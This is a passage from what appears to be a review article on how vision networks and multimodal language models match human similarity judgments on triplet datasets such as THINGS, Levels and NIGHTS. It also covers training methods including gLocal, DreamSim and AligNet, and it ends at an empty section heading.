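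Some other tests overlap with NIGHTS. *Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning* (2025) reports that the visual-similarity questions in BLINK, a set of tests for vision-language models, come from the same source as NIGHTS. Its researchers removed near-duplicates of the BLINK images before training on NIGHTS. Otherwise, a gain on BLINK could come partly from having seen the test images.

A high score on NIGHTS also does not carry over to every kind of triplet. DreamSim scored 65.1% on Wang and colleagues' triplets when people judged overall similarity. Those triplets are harder because they have three possible answers instead of two, the researchers kept disputed ones, and the images are unlike those DreamSim was trained on.

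The best unmodified network also depends on the dataset. Fu and colleagues compared CLIP, OpenCLIP, DINO and MAE, a network that learns by filling in hidden parts of images. MAE did best on BAPPS, DINO on NIGHTS, and CLIP and OpenCLIP on THINGS. This pattern fits the content of the datasets. People compared damaged patches in BAPPS, different images of one subject in NIGHTS, and different kinds of object in THINGS.

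### Three levels of comparison

Levels uses ImageNet photographs and the odd-one-out task. Muttenthaler and colleagues built it to test models on broad and fine distinctions separately, with three kinds of triplet:

| Level | Images in a triplet | Example | Human agreement | Unmodified models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | three different categories | beagle, cup, candelabra | 61.92% | 36.09% to 57.38% |
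| Fine | one category | three beagles | 65.92% | 46.04% to 62.92% |
| Class boundary | two from one category, one from another | two beagles and a cup | 89.21% | 70.37% to 93.67% |

ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds among its 1,000 classes, so over a tenth of randomly drawn photographs would show dogs. To prevent this, the researchers grouped the classes into 717 broader categories, such as "dog", and gave each category the same chance of selection. They then drew one class at random from each selected category, and one, two or three photographs from that class. By this description, a fine triplet of dogs shows a single breed, so Levels has no triplets that compare a beagle, a poodle and a terrier.

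The researchers recruited 508 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and kept 473. Each person judged 330 triplets, plus the catch trials, in about 45 minutes and was paid £7.70 plus a £0.77 bonus, or roughly £11.30 an hour. Each triplet received five answers, enough to measure how much people disagreed on it. The dataset covers nearly 30,000 different triplets, far fewer than the 4.70 million choices in THINGS.

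Unlike the THINGS workers, participants first saw worked examples explaining that a choice could rest on meaning or on appearance. They could answer between 1 and 15 seconds after the images appeared, and missed only 0.27% of trials on average. Born's *Human Evaluation (HumanEval) Codebook* (2024) also lists records of people leaving full-screen mode or switching windows, which could help identify participants who were distracted or using another program to answer. The data are in the public domain, with one raw file per participant, and Born's *Data Repository for the "Levels" dataset* describes them as designed mainly for evaluation.

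### Human agreement and unmodified models

People agreed least on the coarse triplets, probably because images such as a beagle, a cup and a candelabra can reasonably be paired in several ways, and no pairing stands out. In a class-boundary triplet, two images show the same kind of thing, and most people pair them.

Some unmodified networks scored above 89.21% on class-boundary triplets, but the researchers compared models' answers with the majority answer, an easier test than the one used for the human figures.

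ViT-B, a medium-sized network trained on ImageNet labels, scored lowest on coarse triplets. DINOv2, a newer version of DINO that learned without labels from a larger image collection, scored highest but was still about 4.5 points below the human figure. On fine triplets, every unmodified network except the original DINO scored below 58%. On class-boundary triplets, the ImageNet classifiers and the image–text models did well, while CapPa, a network trained to write captions, scored 70.37%.

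Two of these figures are doubtful. The paper reports that ViT-L, a larger version of ViT-B, scored 93.67% on class-boundary triplets before training on human-like judgments and 93.24% afterwards, but lists the change as a 0.62% improvement. The first score is probably a misprint for 92.67%, which would give exactly that improvement. The original DINO has the same score on fine triplets, 62.92%, before and after that training, although the smallest improvement listed for fine triplets is 7.84%. DINO's apparent lead over the other unmodified networks may therefore be an error.

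### Measuring uncertainty with votes and response times

Levels provides two measures of how uncertain people are about a triplet. The first is the entropy of the five answers:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of people who picked each image. Five identical answers give an entropy of zero, and more evenly divided answers give a higher value. Five answers can only divide in five ways, and the last column shows how often each would occur if everyone guessed:

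| Votes | Entropy in bits | Frequency under guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0–0 | 0 | 1.2% |
| 4–1–0 | 0.72 | 12.3% |
| 3–2–0 | 0.97 | 24.7% |
| 3–1–1 | 1.37 | 24.7% |
| 2–2–1 | 1.52 | 37.0% |

Entropy calculated from five answers is a rough measure. If everyone guessed at random, the true entropy would be 1.58 bits, but the average calculated from five answers would be only 1.23 bits. At least four of the five people would agree by chance on about one triplet in seven, and those triplets would look fairly clear.

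The second measure is response time, on the assumption that people take longer when they are less certain. It varies continuously, so it can separate two triplets that both received a 5–0 vote. It is also affected by things unrelated to similarity, such as slow hand movements, distraction or a cluttered photograph. Muttenthaler and colleagues took logarithms of the times to reduce the influence of very slow answers and excluded any above ten seconds, about 2.6% of each person's trials. They also excluded 25 people because a server fault had given them the same set of triplets as someone else.

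They measured a model's uncertainty as the entropy of the three pairwise similarities. In the earlier example, the softmax rule gave the three possible pairs of the cat, the dog and the candelabra probabilities of 73.6%, 10.0% and 16.4%, for an entropy of 1.08 bits. If a model is uncertain about the same triplets as people, its entropy should be higher on the triplets that people answer slowly.

In unmodified networks, model entropy correlated only weakly, if at all, with response time on the harder triplets, at −0.014 to 0.184 for coarse triplets and 0.047 to 0.160 for fine ones. The correlations were higher for class-boundary triplets, at 0.208 to 0.432. Noise in the response times would lower all these correlations, but it cannot fully explain the low values for coarse triplets, because the same networks reached 0.479 to 0.506 on them after training on human-like judgments.

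### One network, three verdicts

How closely ViT-B appears to match human judgments depends heavily on the choice of triplets. It scored 36.09% on coarse triplets, less than three points above guessing, which on its own would suggest that it hardly resembles people. It scored 46.04% on fine triplets. On class-boundary triplets, it was in a group of networks that all scored between about 82% and 94%, which on its own could suggest that it matches people about as well as another person does.

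The network's training explains most of this. ViT-B learned to separate ImageNet classes, which is almost all that a class-boundary triplet tests. Its training did not reward placing a lizard closer to a dog than to a leaf, and Muttenthaler and colleagues found that it placed lizards near some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Training on class labels also did not reward preserving differences between photographs of the same breed.

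The coarse result agrees with earlier work on THINGS, where a ViT-B trained on the same labels scored 38.3%. Nearly all THINGS triplets are coarse in the Levels sense, so that score could not measure how well the network handles class boundaries. Averaging the three levels equally would give ViT-B between 55% and 59%, well above its coarse and fine scores and far below its class-boundary score.

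## Training models on the judgments, 2023 to 2026

Researchers began to train networks on human similarity judgments because the judgments contain information that class labels leave out, such as that a lizard is more like a dog than like a leaf. Peterson and colleagues had already fitted feature weights to people's ratings in 2017, mainly to get better models for psychology. From 2023, researchers also wanted to make the networks better at other tasks.

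### gLocal: rearranging categories without scattering their members

The linear probes fitted to THINGS choices made networks agree with people much more often, but they damaged other parts of the representation. In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) compared the nearest neighbour of each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs in a CLIP network before and after applying such a probe. Only 12.2% of the photographs kept the same neighbour.

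The penalty in the probe is a likely cause, because it pushes every entry of the matrix W towards zero. A feature that separates beagles from poodles, for example, hardly helps to predict the choices of THINGS workers, who saw only one photograph of each kind of object. The penalty therefore shrinks that feature, and the breeds become harder to tell apart.

The team's alternative, gLocal (for "global" and "local"), minimises

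loss = (1 − α) L_choices + α L_local + λ‖W − cI‖²

L_choices measures the misfit to human choices, as in the probe. I is the identity matrix, which leaves every feature unchanged, and c is the average of W's diagonal entries. The last term is therefore zero if W only rescales all features equally, so features that the choices don't constrain can stay as they were. L_local compares each ImageNet photograph's similarities to the others before and after the transformation, and grows if the photograph's neighbourhood changes. α sets the balance between matching human choices and preserving neighbourhoods.

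With gLocal, 76.3% of photographs kept their nearest neighbour. Most of the improvement came from the new penalty, which preserved 73.7% even without L_local. These are the results for CLIP ViT-L/14:

| Measure | Original | Probe | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS odd-one-out accuracy | 46.71% | 60.13% | 60.05% |
| Classification from five examples | 67.71% | 47.62% | 69.91% |
| Anomaly detection | 90.16% | 92.79% | 95.19% |

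The last two rows are averages over several datasets. The anomaly score is the chance that the system rates an image from an unfamiliar class as more unusual than one from the familiar class.

The classification gains were largest for broad categories. Accuracy rose from 65.3% to 71.9% on a test with 13 broad categories, where the images to be classified showed kinds of object absent from the examples. It rose only from 72.2% to 73.0% on the 100 narrower classes of CIFAR-100. Two other CLIP networks lost about half a percentage point on CIFAR-100 and about one point on a texture dataset. ImageNet classifiers improved on the broad categories but hardly at all on the other tests, perhaps because they had not learned the concepts that people use.

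Muttenthaler and colleagues also fitted gLocal to deliberately wrong choices. This either changed nothing or made classification substantially worse, which is good evidence that the gains depended on what people chose.

### DreamSim: training on appearance

gLocal adds a matrix to a finished network, whereas Fu and colleagues modified the networks themselves to make DreamSim. For each NIGHTS triplet, they minimised

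loss = max(0, 0.05 − (d_other − d_chosen))

where d_chosen is the distance from the reference to the image people chose and d_other is the distance to the other candidate. If the distances are 0.30 and 0.32, the network already agrees with people, but the loss is still 0.03. It falls to zero once the gap reaches 0.05.

DreamSim combines the features of DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP. Before any training on the judgments, the combined features matched people's choices on 90.8% of NIGHTS test triplets. Training a small network on top of them raised this to 93.4%. Low-rank adaptation raised it to 96.2%. This method adds small trainable matrices inside a network and leaves its original weights fixed, so only about 0.67% of each model's parameters were trained.

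DreamSim was also useful for image search. When people compared the search results of five similarity measures on a collection of drawings, cartoons and other renditions of objects, they preferred DreamSim's 36.8% of the time. OpenCLIP came second with 28.7%.

The tuning improved agreement with people on BAPPS but reduced it on THINGS. Fu and colleagues take this as a sign that people rely on appearance more than category when they judge automatically. A simpler explanation is that all three images in a NIGHTS triplet show the same subject, so the answer can't depend on category. The training therefore never rewards a network for placing a cat closer to a dog than to a candelabra.

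### AligNet, step by step

THINGS has millions of choices but only 1,854 photographs, which makes it a poor dataset for training a whole network. Muttenthaler and colleagues tried this with DINO and a SigLIP network (a relative of CLIP), and in almost all cases the ability to classify ImageNet photographs from one example fell below that of the original network. For their 2025 work, they therefore used the human choices to build a teacher model, which then labelled a much larger set of triplets. They call the resulting dataset AligNet:

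1. They fit VICE to the THINGS choices and use it to estimate the probability of each possible answer to a triplet, averaging over 50 random draws from its uncertain scores.
2. They fit an affine map, Wx + b, to a large SigLIP network so that its answer probabilities match those from VICE. A penalty like gLocal's keeps the map close to a simple rescaling. This raises the teacher's THINGS accuracy from 44.24% to 61.7%.
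3. They run the teacher on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs and sort these into 500 clusters of similar images.
4. They draw ten million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another, and record the teacher's probabilities for the three possible answers.
5. They train other networks, the students, to reproduce these probabilities.

The clusters matter because three random ImageNet photographs nearly always show unrelated things. Students trained on random triplets were consistently and substantially worse at classifying images from one example. Choosing triplets by ImageNet's labels instead of by cluster worked equally well, so the clusters are mainly useful for applying the method to unlabeled images.

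For a batch of B triplets, the students minimise

loss = (1/B) Σ p log(p/q) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

where p is the teacher's probability for a pair, q is the student's, and the sum covers all three pairs in every triplet. The second term keeps the student's weights, θ, close to their values before this training, θ₀.

Suppose the teacher gives the probabilities from the softmax example: 73.6% for the cat and the dog, 10.0% for the cat and the candelabra, and 16.4% for the dog and the candelabra. A student that gives each pair one-third has a loss of 0.35 on this triplet. A student that gives 90%, 5% and 5% picks the same odd one out as the teacher but has a loss of 0.12 because it is more confident than the teacher. The loss therefore trains students to match the teacher's uncertainty as well as its top choice.

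### How closely the students matched people

The clearest improvement was on the coarse triplets in Levels, which show three different kinds of object. The supplementary results compare AligNet with two simpler methods. In one, the students learn from the teacher without step 2, so it uses no human judgments. In the other, each network gets its own affine map fitted to THINGS, with no further training.

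| Network | Original | Teacher without human data | Affine map only | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 35.45% | 57.75% | 41.84% | 68.60% |
| ViT-B | 36.10% | 56.15% | 40.96% | 67.72% |
| DINO | 52.44% | 55.86% | 57.82% | 65.70% |
| DINOv2 | 57.38% | 49.37% | 66.09% | 68.56% |
| SigLIP ViT-B | 46.88% | 51.72% | 68.17% | 68.47% |

Imitating a stronger network without any human data accounted for about 20 of the 32 points ViT-B gained. The same training made DINOv2 worse, but adding the human data improved it. For SigLIP, the affine map was enough, and training on the ten million triplets added almost nothing to its coarse score.

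The article's main text gives the range after AligNet training as 65.70% to 68.56%, although ViT-L's score in the table is slightly higher. All these scores exceed the human agreement score of 61.92%, but this doesn't show that the networks judge similarity better than people. Muttenthaler and colleagues gave the networks an easier comparison than they gave people, as in the earlier 60–40 example. The question of whether a beagle belongs with a cup or a candelabra also has no correct answer, so a high score shows only that a network's answers are typical of people's.

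The students' uncertainty also correlated more strongly with people's response times than before, with a correlation of about 0.5 on coarse triplets. Disagreement among the five people had a lower correlation with response time, 0.325, probably because five votes are a rough measure of uncertainty.

Gains were smaller on fine triplets, as one would expect given that THINGS lacks within-category comparisons. The student models scored 58.93% to 62.92%, below the human score of 65.92%. AligNet made no clear difference on Peterson's separate sets of fruits, furniture and vegetables.

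The supplementary tables also help clarify two doubtful Levels figures. They give ViT-L's class-boundary score as 93.67% before AligNet training and 94.24% afterwards, so the 93.24% in the article's main text is probably a misprint of the later score. They also confirm that DINO scored 62.92% on fine triplets both before and after, so its lead over the other networks before training appears to be real.

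In another check, 49 people rated the similarity of 200 pairs of photographs, chosen because two versions of ViT-B gave them the most different similarity scores. The first version had learned from the teacher with human data, and the second from the teacher without it. People's ratings correlated at 0.641 with the first version's scores and at −0.122 with the second's. The instructions favoured the first version by telling people to ignore superficial visual features, so the result shows that this version captures meaning better, but not that it measures similarity better in general.

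The researchers warn against treating agreement with people as the only goal. They write that human judgment is "full of flaws, intrinsic contradictions and discrepancies", and that a perfect match may not always be desirable in a technical system. They suggest that future work look for ways to learn from human knowledge without copying human imperfections. AligNet has no step that separates the two, so if people consistently group objects for a poor reason, VICE assigns that grouping a high probability and the teacher passes it on.

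### Gains and losses on other tasks

AligNet improved results in 32 of 40 tests of classification from one example per class, across four networks and ten datasets. Every network tested also improved, by up to 9.5 percentage points, on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that networks tend to misclassify but people usually recognise.

On one-example tasks, student models improved almost as much when their teacher had not been trained on human judgments. Muttenthaler and colleagues attribute the gains largely to the teacher and the training method. The human data added a small but statistically significant improvement.

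The human data may matter more for BREEDS, a set of tests in which a classifier learns a broad category from some of its members and must recognise others. For example, it might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and be tested on poodles. Even the SigLIP teacher, which had labelled the AligNet triplets, improved on BREEDS after training on them.

AligNet does not replace ordinary training. A ViT-B trained only on AligNet did almost as well as the other students on THINGS and on some of the BREEDS tests. But when given one example per class, it classified only about 27% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 56% for a SigLIP network of the same size. Models seem to learn broad categories from the triplets much better than they learn the details that separate one class from another.

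However, the training made SigLIP networks slightly worse at recognising blurred or noisy photographs and artistic renditions. SigLIP2, a newer and stronger version, gained little or got worse on several robustness tests. On BAPPS, most changes were tiny, though DINO became significantly worse at judging one group of distortions. Newer networks may benefit less from this method, at least with the same teacher.

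Tuning on NIGHTS helps with different tasks. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) cites evidence that this tuning improves object counting, image segmentation and finding other pictures of the same item. The paper reports that models such as DreamSim and gLocal make it easier to work out from brain recordings what a person was viewing. However, tuning on NIGHTS mostly lowers accuracy in classifying natural photographs. It trains models to attend to pose, colour and the number of objects, which helps with counting but can mislead them when two species look alike.

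Hu, Wang and Zhao (2025), in *Beginning With You*, used NIGHTS judgments before the main training instead of after it. They set the starting weights of a CLIP image encoder with the judgments, then trained it on image–text pairs. They report better results on 29 classification tests and two retrieval tests, without tuning for any of them. If this holds for larger models, it would suggest that human judgments can influence what a network learns later, as well as correct a network that is already trained.

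Training on the judgments might also make networks easier for people to understand. In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) showed people what a feature responds to and asked them to predict where it would respond in a new image. Features from self-supervised networks and large general-purpose ones were consistently harder to predict than those from networks trained on labels.

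*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) found a strong correlation between how interpretable networks are and how well they match coarse human similarity judgments. It found no significant link between interpretability and whether networks used the same image regions as people. But the reported p-values imply that these comparisons covered only about six networks, so the correlation is weak evidence that tuning a network on human judgments would make it easier to understand.

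### Which tests are still fair

A network trained on human choices needs a test set that differs from its training data in relevant ways. Fu and colleagues split the NIGHTS triplets at random, using 80% for training and 10% each for validation and testing. DreamSim's 96.2% score is therefore a fair estimate of its accuracy only on new triplets made with the same image generator and filtered for unanimous answers.

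The official THINGS training and test sets use the same 1,854 photographs. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested gLocal on objects left out of the fitting, as they had with the earlier probes. For AligNet, they fitted VICE to the official training triplets, so the teacher's score of 61.7% may partly reflect learning about particular photographs. This advantage is probably small, since gLocal reached 60.05% on new objects with a different network.

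The tests of the AligNet students differ in how much they hold out:

| Test | Photographs | Task |
|---|---|---|
| THINGS | same as those used to fit the teacher | odd one out |
| Levels | ImageNet, also the source of the training photographs | odd one out |
| BREEDS | ImageNet, also the source of the training photographs | classification |
| Cichy and King | from other collections | arranging images on a screen |

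Levels uses answers from new participants, and a Levels triplet is very unlikely to be among the ten million used for training, because the photographs allow about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ combinations. But the students may have trained on some of the same photographs, with labels from a teacher fitted to the same task. The category members meant to be new in BREEDS are also not entirely new to the students, because AligNet uses photographs from all 1,000 ImageNet classes. A student may already have learned from the teacher that poodles belong near Dalmatians.

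The arrangement datasets are the strongest evidence that the students learned something general about how people judge similarity, because no student had trained on these arrangements and the task doesn't involve picking an odd one out. ViT-B's correlation with human judgments rose from 0.056 to 0.748 on Cichy's images and from 0.046 to 0.660 on King's.

After AligNet training, the students no longer differed significantly from one another on THINGS or the arrangement datasets. Some convergence is expected because they all learned from one teacher, but the tests may also miss remaining differences. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that average scores can hide differences between models that succeed on different images. Comparing the students' errors triplet by triplet would help to show whether they have become alike.

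An unmodified network's THINGS score can show whether learning from labels or captions leads to human-like similarity, but once the network has trained on THINGS choices, its score mainly shows how well that training worked.

Training on a different kind of human data avoids part of this problem. In *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision*, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2025) trained networks to match the structure of people's brain responses to 150 kinds of object. Accuracy on THINGS rose from 43.74% to 49.94%, still well below AligNet's 59% to 63%. But the networks had not been fitted to any odd-one-out choices, so the gain is better evidence that they learned something from the brain data that also matters for similarity judgments.

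None of these tests was designed to check whether the results hold for different groups of people. A stricter test would use people unlike the paid online participants in THINGS and Levels, and objects that appear in neither THINGS nor ImageNet.

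## Language models answering the triplet task, 2023 to 2026

Researchers can ask a chat model the odd-one-out question in words, which they could not do with most of the vision networks in earlier comparisons. This lets them test commercial models whose internal representations are not public, but the result depends on how they ask the question.

### What changes when researchers ask in words

A text-only model gets the names of the three objects, sometimes with definitions. If the photographed dog wears a shiny metal tag, human participants can see it, but the model has no information about it. Multimodal models, which process images as well as text, can get the photographs themselves.

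Because many models favour one position, Wang and colleagues present each triplet in all six orders and average the results. A model that always picks the left-hand image picks each object in two of the six orders, so its averaged choices are split equally among the three objects. With a single order, the same model's choices would look like judgments about the objects.

Repeated sampling measures how consistent a model's answers are, but the result depends on the temperature, which works as in the softmax rule. Suppose a model's internal scores for two answers differ by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, the odds are about 1.05 to 1, so repeated answers would split almost evenly. At 0.01, the odds are about 148 to 1, so nearly all the answers would be the same.

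Asking a model to judge triplets and comparing its vectors can give different results. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) tried both methods on two open models, using the 48 THINGS objects for which people had judged every triplet. For Qwen2-VL, a multimodal model, the similarity matrix from its answers correlated with the human matrix at 0.70, and the matrix from its vectors at 0.42. For Llama 3.1, which accepts only text, the figures were 0.51 and 0.49. The vectors for Qwen2-VL came only from the part that processes images, so its larger gap may reflect what the rest of the model adds.

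### Millions of answers from ChatGPT and Gemini

In their main study, Du and colleagues collected 4.7 million answers from each of two models, using the same triplets that people had judged. They gave ChatGPT-3.5 the object names with definitions from sources such as WordNet and Wikipedia, and showed Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 the three photographs side by side. When Gemini did not answer because it had flagged an image as sensitive, the researchers replaced the image.

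They asked ChatGPT to give its answer first and then explain it, so the explanation could not influence the choice. They then fitted SPoSE to each model's answers, as others had done with people's answers.

| Measure | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in predicting the same source's held-out choices | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Estimated noise ceiling | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
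| Predicted against measured similarity, 48 objects | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Assigning 1,112 objects to 18 categories | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Dimensions needed per object | 3 to 8 | 2 to 10 | 7 to 13 |

The 63.4% in the first row is how often Gemini's dimensions predicted Gemini's own choices, not how often Gemini agreed with people.

The ceilings for the two models are surprisingly low. Du and colleagues asked about 1,000 triplets 14 to 25 times each at a temperature of 0.01, which should make nearly all the repeats identical and put the ceiling close to 100%. Changes in the order of the objects could explain the variation, but they describe using the same prompt each time and do not discuss the discrepancy. If the true ceilings are higher, the dimensions capture less of the models' predictable behaviour than the reported 87% and 86%.

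The researchers kept the top 66 dimensions for each model to match the human number, so the match is not a finding. They did find that prediction stopped improving at around 60 dimensions for both models and people.

Of the 66 dimensions for each model, 31 of ChatGPT's and 42 of Gemini's correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension. Many of these matches are loose, since two dimensions with a correlation of 0.4 share only 16% of their variation. Both models had dimensions for animals, food and technology. They also split some categories more finely than people did, with ChatGPT separating wild animals from livestock and fruit from vegetables. Neither had dimensions for individual colours such as red or black.

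On the 48 objects, the language and multimodal models matched people's similarities better than vision networks did, but two details of the method favour them. Du and colleagues computed the vision networks' choices from their vectors but had the chat models answer the question, and for Qwen2-VL that difference alone added 0.28 to the score. They also divided each correlation by the geometric mean of the two matrices' reliabilities. For example, a raw correlation of 0.6 with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.9 becomes 0.71. This standard correction for noise raises the scores of inconsistent models the most.

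### The comparison with brain data

Du and colleagues also compared the dimensions with brain scans of four people who had viewed photographs of natural scenes. Neither chat model had judged these photographs, so the researchers used CLIP's features to predict the photographs' scores on each dimension.

The researchers used the predicted scores to compute similarities between the photographs, then correlated these with similarities between local patterns of brain activity. ChatGPT's dimensions matched the brain data about 60% as well as human dimensions did, and Gemini's about 85% as well. When the researchers instead predicted each voxel's activity from a weighted sum of the dimensions, the figures rose to 90% for ChatGPT and nearly 100% for Gemini.

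The voxel result is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three sets of scores are weighted sums of the same CLIP features, and a second weighted sum can recover much of what they share. The similarity result is harder to explain by shared CLIP features, because Gemini's dimensions were also a better match than CLIP-derived dimensions for brain regions that respond to scenes, bodies and faces.

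### Scores for newer models

Both of these chat models are long obsolete. In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, E, Du and colleagues (2026) tested newer open multimodal models on 453,642 held-out THINGS triplets. The results in the last two rows are based on a sixth of those triplets. They also fine-tuned each model.

| Model | Immediate answer | Step-by-step reasoning | After fine-tuning |
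|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 41.48% | 53.37% | 56.81% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 40.46% | 52.28% | 56.99% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 37.09% | 55.38% | 56.21% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | not reported | 56.63% | 59.29% |
| Gemma 3 12B | not reported | 55.77% | 57.28% |

Reasoning before answering raised scores by 12 to 18 percentage points. The largest Qwen3-VL model was barely better than guessing when it answered immediately, but was the best of the three when it reasoned first. A low score for immediate answers is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the relevant knowledge. The older Qwen2.5-VL beat the similarly sized Qwen3-VL, so newer models do not always match human judgments more closely.

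For the fine-tuning, E and colleagues used 80,000 triplets, each with the human choice and a written reason for it. They removed each of the 66 human dimensions in turn to find the one whose removal most changed the predicted choice. Another language model, rather than a person, then wrote the reason based on that dimension. A separate model checked a sample of these reasons and judged only about 70% of them logically valid.

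The fine-tuned models still scored below the 60% to 61.5% that linear probes of the best vision networks reached in 2022. The probes' test was also harder because it used only new objects.

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested two commercial models trained on both text and images, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the Levels dataset. At all three levels, both models did about as well as the better unmodified vision networks or slightly better, but substantially worse than the networks trained on AligNet's human-like similarity judgments.

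### Which training ingredients matter

In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) compared 77 open models with 100 million to 42 billion parameters. They asked each model which of two objects was more similar to a third, such as whether a lion is more similar to a banjo or a car. The questions used the names of 128 THINGS objects, and each model gave 35,000 answers.

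The researchers fitted a 30-dimensional map to each model's answers, then rotated and scaled it to match a map of the human judgments as closely as possible. The score is the share of variation in the human map that the model's map explains.

Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, was the strongest predictor of a high score. Models with wider internal layers and those that could process longer texts also did better. Larger models scored higher on average (the correlation between score and number of parameters was 0.45), but size had no clear separate effect once the analysis included the other factors.

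Studdiford and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning brings models' representations closer to people's. Part of the effect may come from models getting better at following instructions. A model without this tuning may fail to follow the question and give erratic answers, which would produce a poor map regardless of what it had learned about the objects. Scores on a separate test of following instructions correlated at 0.68 with the match to people, which fits this explanation.

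Training on images gave no advantage, and predicted slightly lower scores after accounting for the other ingredients. However, the study included few multimodal models and gave them only the objects' names, so it does not show whether they use photographs well. All the results are correlations across existing models, which differ in many ways at once.

Some open models scored higher than GPT-5.4, a much more capable commercial model. General ability is related to how closely a model's similarity judgments match people's, but a more capable model does not always match them better.

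### Shared dimensions in ratings of rocks

Comparing similarity matrices can hide agreement on individual dimensions, because a model may use the same dimensions as people but weight them differently. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, using 360 photographs of rocks. They asked models to rate the visual similarity of all 64,620 pairs from 1 to 9, then used non-metric scaling to place the rocks in eight dimensions.

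Each model's map was rotated to fit the human one, and positions on the two maps were then correlated along each dimension. The average correlation was 0.76 for Qwen2.5-VL 72B, about 0.75 for GPT-4o and 0.72 for Llama 4 Scout. GPT-4o matched people very well on lightness (0.93) and shininess (0.91), but poorly on whether a rock was more red or green (0.32). With ten dimensions instead of eight, the red-green correlation rose to 0.80, so GPT-4o's ratings contained information about hue that the eight-dimensional map had lost.

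Changing the prompt mattered less here than for the odd-one-out task. GPT-4o gave too many low ratings, so the researchers wrote a second prompt that encouraged it to use the middle of the scale. The ratings from the two prompts correlated at 0.923 and produced nearly identical maps, because non-metric scaling uses only the order of the ratings.

The researchers also used the maps to predict how people sort rocks into categories they have learned. In their model, the probability of choosing a category depends on the rock's total similarity to the examples of that category. In the simplest case, a rock with a total similarity of 3 to one category and 1 to the only other has a 75% chance of being put in the first.

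Maps from GPT-4o and Llama 4 predicted people's choices better than the map from human ratings did, probably because most pairs had only one or two human ratings. Sanders and colleagues suggest that the models capture a "denoised" form of human perception. A fair test of that idea would compare the models' maps with one based on many human ratings per pair.

### Do matching dimensions show human-like concepts?

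The case that language models form human-like concepts rests on agreement among many different comparisons. Du and colleagues studied models that had not been trained to reproduce human similarity judgments. They found dimensions in these models that people can name, that partly match human ones and that help predict brain activity. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) makes a similar argument about models trained only on text. The representations these models formed when inferring concepts predicted human judgments and matched patterns of brain activity.

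One reply is that similar answers can come from different processes. In an example from Du and colleagues, people grouped objects by the colour red, while ChatGPT grouped them by whether they were protective. Such a difference is hidden when a model makes the same choice as people for another reason.

E and colleagues told Qwen3-VL 4B which dimension had most influenced the predicted human choice and asked it to reason from that dimension. Its accuracy fell from 53.37% to 49.01%. This is some evidence that the model reasons differently from people, since the hint should have helped if it reasoned as they do. It is not conclusive, because the hint came from SPoSE rather than from people and forced the model to ignore every other property.

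Another reply is that text about objects already contains much of this structure, and the evidence for this is strong. FastText, which derives word vectors from patterns in text, matched people notably well in the study by Studdiford and colleagues, despite being far smaller than any of the language models. The text vectors that Zheng and colleagues tested in 2019 predicted 49.3% of THINGS choices. A language model can therefore match many human judgments by learning how people write about objects. This origin does not make the structure any less human-like, since people also learn about objects from language.

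*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with human ratings of about 4,442 words. The models matched people well on features such as emotion but poorly on those tied to the senses and movement, which suggests a limit to what models can learn from text. An earlier version, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), found that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 and linked the gain to GPT-4's training on images.

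ChatGPT's lack of colour dimensions fits this pattern, but the prompt may also be responsible, because a dictionary definition of an umbrella does not give the colour of the one in the photograph. When Du and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 detailed descriptions of the images instead of definitions, dimensions for colour and texture appeared.

Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, raise the broader possibility that the methods that turn data into vectors may themselves create shared structure. Du and colleagues tested a simple version of this by running SPoSE on choices generated from random vectors, and the resulting dimensions had no recognisable meaning. SPoSE therefore does not produce meaningful categories from noise, but it could still make two structured systems look more alike than they are, because it describes both with a few non-negative dimensions.

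### Could the models have seen the answers?

The THINGS choices are public, so a model may have trained on them. *Centaur* (2024) presents a language model fine-tuned on records of psychology experiments, including 2,611,240 THINGS choices from 11,122 people. The records list the object names in each triplet and the person's answer, such as "diskette" for a prune, nail polish and a diskette.

Although Centaur had seen many published choices, it matched 51.96% of held-out choices in the tests by E and colleagues, slightly less than the Qwen3-VL models that reasoned step by step. Centaur works from names rather than photographs, which puts it at a disadvantage, but the result suggests that seeing many such choices does not by itself make a model good at predicting others.

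Most triplets have only one recorded answer, so a model that had memorised all the answers would score close to 100%, far above the noise ceiling of about 68%. None of the models in these tests scores near 100%. Partial memorisation is harder to rule out, because a model that had memorised 10% of the answers and matched half of the rest would score 55%, about the same as several models in the table.

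A model could also have learned from articles that describe the human dimensions, which would not show up as memorised answers. Studdiford and colleagues repeated their analysis with 213 emotion words and again found that instruction tuning mattered most, so that finding does not depend on exposure to THINGS. The best check on claims about agreement with people would be new human choices about new objects, collected after the model's training ended.

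### Can simulated answers replace participants?

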